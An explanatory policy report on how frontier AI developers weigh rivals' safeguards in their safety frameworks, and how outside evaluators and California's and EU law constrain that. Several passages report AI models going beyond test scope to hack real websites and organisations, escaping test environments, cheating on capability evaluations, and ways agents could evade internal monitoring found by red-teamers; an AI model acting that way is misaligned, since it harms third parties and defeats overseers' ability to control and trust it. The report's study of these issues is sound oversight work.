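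### Rivals in Risk Reports and model reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its rewritten policy. For each threat, Anthropic considers both marginal and absolute risk. It rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible," and the risk from new kinds of weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. It wrote that each rating held on both measures. Because Anthropic considered these risks low without subtracting anything for rivals, it had no need to cite their conduct to justify its own.

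Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk that would exist "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours." This is a good way to test whether Anthropic's conduct would be acceptable if every developer acted the same way. But it leaves out the careless developers that exist, so a rival could release a model without safeguards and raise the total risk to the public without changing Anthropic's rating.

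Anthropic also considers rivals in the report's assessment of costs and benefits. It admits that it may speed up other developers, who might train on its models' answers, infer its methods or attract more investment because of its success. Those developers could then build similarly dangerous systems without similar safeguards. But it argues that staying among the leaders lets it make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy. It concluded that continuing passed a cost-benefit test, and warned that it might have to rely more on the benefits if the risks grew. Competition could therefore affect a decision to proceed even if Anthropic never lowered a safeguard.

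Anthropic also listed five changes to its weapons safeguards since May 2025, and redacted one of them entirely. It had put less effort into reviewing conversations after the fact, because it had not found the results useful enough. It had repeatedly altered its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous answers, to make them more robust and to cut costs. Anthropic did not mention rivals in either explanation, although cost is one of the main ways competition puts pressure on a safeguard.

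Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Anthropic supports its case that misalignment poses little risk with eight claims, all about its own models, its monitoring or its analysis of the threat. It raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low," attributing the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

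Google DeepMind publishes its test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. It found that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached any of its Critical Capability Levels, so it did not have to judge whether a dangerous model's safeguards were good enough, the stage at which its framework takes rivals' safeguards into account. This is weak evidence about its newer and more capable models. The framework also doesn't require Google DeepMind to disclose that a rival's model influenced a decision, so a safety report that never mentions rivals would not show that the clause went unused.

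### What confirming a rival's safeguards would take

Suppose that in early 2026 OpenAI had wanted to check whether Anthropic's protections against biological misuse were comparable to its own. It could have paid for ordinary accounts and hired testers to attack the filters, which would have shown how the filters performed for ordinary customers. The rest of the comparison would have depended on information that Anthropic controlled.

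The outsiders who know most about Anthropic's filters are probably the people it pays to break them. It offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on many questions. In February it reported more than 100 active participants a month. They must sign non-disclosure agreements, so OpenAI could not simply have asked them what they had found. Anthropic did volunteer that privately found jailbreaks had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it knew of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly.

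Testers with ordinary accounts would also have missed the users who were exempt from the filters. Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and exempted a few hundred other users. It also offered unfiltered models on isolated networks to US government staff with security clearances. A comparison of safeguards would have to cover how Anthropic vets such users and whether anyone could steal their access. The exemptions may be sensible, since vaccine researchers need answers that a filter would block.

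Some gaps stayed hidden for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to trace, so the gap may have done no harm. But an assessor who tested the public product during those eleven months and assumed the filters worked the same way everywhere would have been wrong.

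Williams and colleagues warned that an assessor who misses a rival's hidden safeguards will make the rival look more dangerous than it is. The contractor chats are an example of the opposite mistake, in which hidden weaknesses make a rival look safer than it is. That mistake is less harmful to the assessing company's own customers, because it gives the company no excuse to relax its safeguards. But a company that must match a careful rival, as Anthropic must in some circumstances, could match protections that the rival only claims to have.

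Sometimes a rival doesn't know about its own security failures. Mowshowitz points out that in one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If OpenAI had asked before then whether Anthropic's test environments were secure, Anthropic could have honestly given the wrong answer.

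### What outside tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies and is the obvious source of independent evidence. Much of its published work concerns what models can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considered this result support for OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. A competitor that had to confirm that OpenAI had crossed that threshold could cite this finding. But the institute ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, so they don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were comparable to the competitor's.

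The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in the same way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. These results are useful evidence of how the model behaves without the safeguards, but not of how often the safeguards would have stopped it.

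Even the capability results can be misleading. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that seems to have completed a difficult task may have exploited a flaw in the test instead. A company looking for a reason to lower its safeguards could take such a score at face value and wrongly conclude that a rival had crossed a threshold.

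The institute also tests filters. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This comparison is close to what a clause about rivals needs, because the same testers attacked both models. But the institute did not name the models, so a company could not use the result to show that a particular rival was careless.

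The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It lists AI models by name and shows how often their agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9 percent, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8 percent.

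These figures let readers compare companies on the same test, which the companies' own reports do not. Google's two models were nearly as far apart as the best and worst in the whole comparison, so "a rival's safeguards" is too coarse a phrase. But cheating on a task is a tendency of the model, and the trackers' scenarios do not show whether a company filters dangerous questions, vets its customers or guards its weights. A model that almost never cheats could still give a patient attacker good advice on growing a pathogen.

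### Models that never leave the company

Outside testers can buy access to a public model, but not to one that a company keeps for its own staff. Anthropic has had at least one such model that was stronger than anything it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on August 14 that Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

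Competitors learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered events up to July 15. Its information was therefore a month old when it was published, and the next report might be up to six months away. Anthropic's promises to delay and OpenAI's clause about rivals both depend partly on models that other companies have developed but not released. A company trying to apply either rule would often have to rely on its competitor's last disclosure, if there was one.

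METR has come closest to seeing inside several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part. No auditor had that kind of access to several developers in 2024. But the study was about the risk that these agents would act against their own company, for instance by setting up a hidden copy of themselves, and a comparison with rivals is least useful for that kind of risk. The study also covered only four weeks, and some of the models that mattered most later in the year came after it.

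### How far METR could check Anthropic

METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's two Risk Reports, with different amounts of access each time. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the February report. METR then reviewed two sections of the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

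| Review | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026: automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low |
| October 2026: misalignment | Only the internal version of the August report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026: automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July |

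The October review best shows what an outsider can do with a company's own account alone. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but gave little of the credit for it to the company's safeguards or alignment work. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

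Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival with only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues did not inspect the monitoring systems themselves, so they could not say how much weaker it was.

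Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. The public has only METR's statement in the review as evidence of this. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known it existed.

Better access let METR question a specific judgment. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it had not yet met its threshold for automated research. After studying the company's internal data for the November review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. When METR (2026) released its review of the February report,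 it expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the two had discussed.

None of these reviews tested Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors. METR checked Anthropic's claims about itself, which are easier to verify because the company has the evidence and can choose to share it. An evaluator would need similar access to a rival to check a claim that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

It has recently become more realistic for outsiders to tell whether a company has used its clause. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other evaluators, who may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

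METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had already tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks with deep access to the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they began. Their three weeks covered one safeguard at one company, and a full comparison of two companies would need the same work on filters, customer checks and security at both.

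METR is now better placed than any other outsider to say whether Anthropic's safeguards are comparable to OpenAI's. It presumably could not privately tell one company what it learns at the other, so it would have to publish the comparison. Either company could then redact the details readers would need to check it.

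## Do frontier AI laws restrict these clauses?

California's law restricts these clauses only a little, and the European Union's code of practice restricts them somewhat more. In California, a company must follow its published framework, but it chooses the contents and may include a clause about rivals. Under the EU code, a company may proceed only if it judges the risk from its own model acceptable, with no exception for a careless rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with these laws, and they keep their passages about rivals in voluntary policies.

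### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025*, the full text in the policy archive AGORA, requires a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists this duty under "transparency," although companies must follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

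The company has to describe its approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its unreleased model weights. The legislature did not specify where to set the thresholds, which safeguards they should trigger, or how much risk is too much. A company can therefore comply easily by promising little, and each further promise adds a way to break the law.

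Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could lower a safeguard and tell the public four weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it commits the company to publishing changes on or before the day they take effect. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a company could probably justify lowering a safeguard by saying that its rivals don't have it.

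Other companies' models do matter to the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company may leave out information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model," such as a textbook. Information that is publicly available only from a rival's chatbot still counts. Anthropic made nearly the same distinction in its 2023 footnote about a race to the bottom.

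This wording affects only whether a risk counts as catastrophic, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind take rivals into account when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. The wording may also leave a gap, because a company could argue that a rival model's answers were available from another kind of source once someone had posted them on an ordinary website.

### Does using a clause count as following the framework?

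If a company copied OpenAI's marginal-risk section into its California framework, it could probably loosen its biology filters after a rival published an unguarded model without being in violation, as long as it met the section's conditions. A company without such a clause would be in violation if it loosened the filters, unless it amended its framework first.

SB 53 would, however, give the conditions more force. If the company loosened its filters without rigorously confirming what the rival had done, or without publicly acknowledging the change, it would have violated its own framework, and the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Google DeepMind's looser wording, which makes a rival's safeguards one consideration among several, would be almost impossible to violate. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to draft these clauses loosely, since it has the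 most force over the most carefully drafted one.

It is unclear whether using a clause would also count as a material change to the framework, which would require a published justification. OpenAI's section allows it to adjust the level of safeguards it requires, which sounds like changing the rules. OpenAI could reply that it had only applied a rule it had already published. If staff merely gave some weight to rivals' models when judging whether safeguards were sufficient, they would not have changed the framework on either reading.

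The law may still reveal such decisions in other ways. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If a comparison with a rival decided the outcome, an honest summary should mention it. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed. Employees who work on these risks, and are the most likely to know why a filter was loosened, may also report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

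A company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be making a statement about how it manages that risk if it kept its promise to show that its safeguards are more protective than a rival's. The law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that had investigated its rival properly would face fairly low legal risk even if its claim turned out to be wrong.

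The Attorney General might have to argue with a company over what the company's own framework means. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on a test called MASK, well past the company's limit. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A company would have even more room to defend its reading of a clause about rivals, because those clauses use words as vague as "comparable" and "similar."

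### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply, and all three companies have signed it. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

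Signatories must adopt and implement a framework, much as in California. They must also keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed it, and give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, within five business days of approving it. Under the chapter's Measure 4.2, which goes beyond SB 53, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A company could not defend a release merely by showing that a clause in its framework allowed it.

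This is close to a ceiling on the risk from each model, but each company sets its own ceiling. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a margin for error in case, for example, its safeguards fail. The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk. The result is similar to Google DeepMind's "acceptable level," but a regulator can read the company's reasoning.

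A rival's model could influence whether a signatory to the code judges a risk acceptable. Signatories must gather information that does not depend on their own model, and one method the code suggests is a market analysis of what other models can do. They must then consider this information when making that judgment. A company could use it to argue that its model adds little to what attackers already have, so the code does not clearly rule out judging a model by its marginal risk.

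The drafters probably didn't have that use in mind. They expected that signatories would often need to adopt at least the state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. Their reference point is therefore the most advanced practice in the field rather than the practice of its least careful developer.

### Where the code allows comparisons

The European chapter does allow two comparisons with other models. Under the first, a model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

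This exemption is much narrower than Google DeepMind's comparison, under which security may be adequate if it matches that of similar models. Suppose Google had a model better than any downloadable one, and every competitor secured its equivalent poorly. Under its own framework, Google could treat equally poor security as adequate. The code would still require Google, like any signatory, to defend the weights against insiders and against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Google would also have to adopt listed measures, such as background checks and encryption, or alternatives that achieve the same goals.

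Neither the exemption nor Google DeepMind's comparison accounts for a model that copies its own weights out of the company, which the chapter counts as an insider threat. This danger is probably smaller if the model is weaker than one already in circulation.

The second comparison can spare a signatory some work, such as outside testing, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model." A reference model must either predate the chapter or have passed a full assessment that the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know a great deal about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A rival's careless model would fail the last requirement, and a rival's closed model would usually fail the knowledge requirement. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic using its largest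 model, if it had shown that model was safe, to support a smaller one with similar safeguards.

For each model it sells, a signatory must also give the AI Office a report that justifies the risk as acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This could help settle what happens when a careless rival improves its safeguards, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave open. If a company had accepted weaker filters because a rival's model was unguarded, the rival fixing its filters would be an obvious condition to list. Once that happened, the company would have to update its report and, if the risk was no longer acceptable, strengthen its safeguards.

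The AI Office is also unusually well placed to check companies' claims about rivals, because it receives reports on safeguards from every signatory. It has to protect confidential information, so it could not pass one company's report to another, but it could notice if a company described a competitor inaccurately.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes |
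| Limit on risk | Whatever the company writes | The company may proceed only if it finds the model's risk acceptable, by criteria it must justify |
| Changes to the framework | Public, with a justification, within 30 days | To the AI Office, with reasons, within five business days of approval |
| Other companies' models | Information available only from AI models still counts toward catastrophic risk | Reference models must be acceptably safe; weaker models than a downloadable one are exempt from security duties |
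| What regulators receive | Summaries of risk assessments | Full reports on each model |

### Which document is legally binding?

OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document contains no clause that lets the company lower safeguards because of a rival. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk." The document does not define an acceptable level, and it lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. Rivals' models could therefore still affect the decision.

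The marginal-risk section appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as going beyond legal requirements in some situations. If OpenAI loosened its biology filters because of a rival, the *Preparedness Framework* would require it to announce the change. Staying silent would break a voluntary promise, but it would not violate OpenAI's California framework as long as OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable. The Attorney General might still argue that the published promise had become misleading, but that would be a harder case to make.

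OpenAI also left some of its stricter commitments out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes a top tier of cyberattack ability in much the same terms as the Critical threshold, but does not repeat the instruction to halt development at that point. Whether OpenAI properly halted work on Astra is therefore mainly a question about its voluntary policy.

Anthropic made the same division earlier, in December 2025, when it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 and other legal requirements and wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It repeats this in *Voluntary Commitments*, an overview on its website. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework covers risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response, but does not mention competitors. One reason for the separation is that the two documents concern different amounts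 of harm. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as threats to human existence, whereas California's definition begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

As a result, Anthropic's promises to delay a model depending on what its rivals do are in the voluntary document, and Anthropic kept them there in version 3.4. If Anthropic broke one of these promises, California could probably not penalise it for failing to follow its legal framework, unless that framework contained the same promise.

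It is less clear which document Google relies on in California. If it uses the *Frontier Safety Framework* itself, its comparisons with other companies' models are part of a binding document, and Google would comply with the law by using them. If it has a separate legal framework, as the other two companies do, the comparisons might have no legal standing. Either way, Google must also satisfy the EU code, under which matching a competitor's weak security is not enough.

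### The test case of February 2026

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In its December post, it added that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments "as competition intensifies." Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise on safeguards, largely because of what competitors might do.

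Model Republic argues that this shows a way safety commitments can fail that current laws cannot address. That seems right, but the separation between the two documents only partly explains why. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would still have allowed the change as long as the company published the new text and a justification within 30 days, which it did at length. The law might have prevented Anthropic from making the change without disclosing it.

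### Enforcement

Lawyers and policy researchers mostly describe SB 53 as modest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it a very light-touch approach. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, notes that earlier proposals would have included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. Members of the public cannot sue a company for breaking its framework, because only the Attorney General can enforce that part of the law. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

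New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's SB 53, so it probably treats the clauses about rivals the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Lawmakers who build on what companies already do are likely to accept the companies' exceptions too.

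European regulators have stronger powers, including fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but may not have the staff to use them fully. The chapter's drafters, when they finished it in 2025, called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI, which a regulator would need to do to judge a company's claims about its rivals. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* expected enforcement to be gradual.

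Regulators have begun to act against AI companies, though not over these clauses. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would also place few limits on models that a company only tests internally.

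A federal law could also override California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. In a June 2026 proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it adopts a rigorous system of its own, including an agency with the power to act on the results of safety tests. Such an agency could require the same safeguards of every leading developer, which would remove much of the companies' stated reason for having clauses about rivals. It would have less effect on developers abroad or companies too small for the law to cover.
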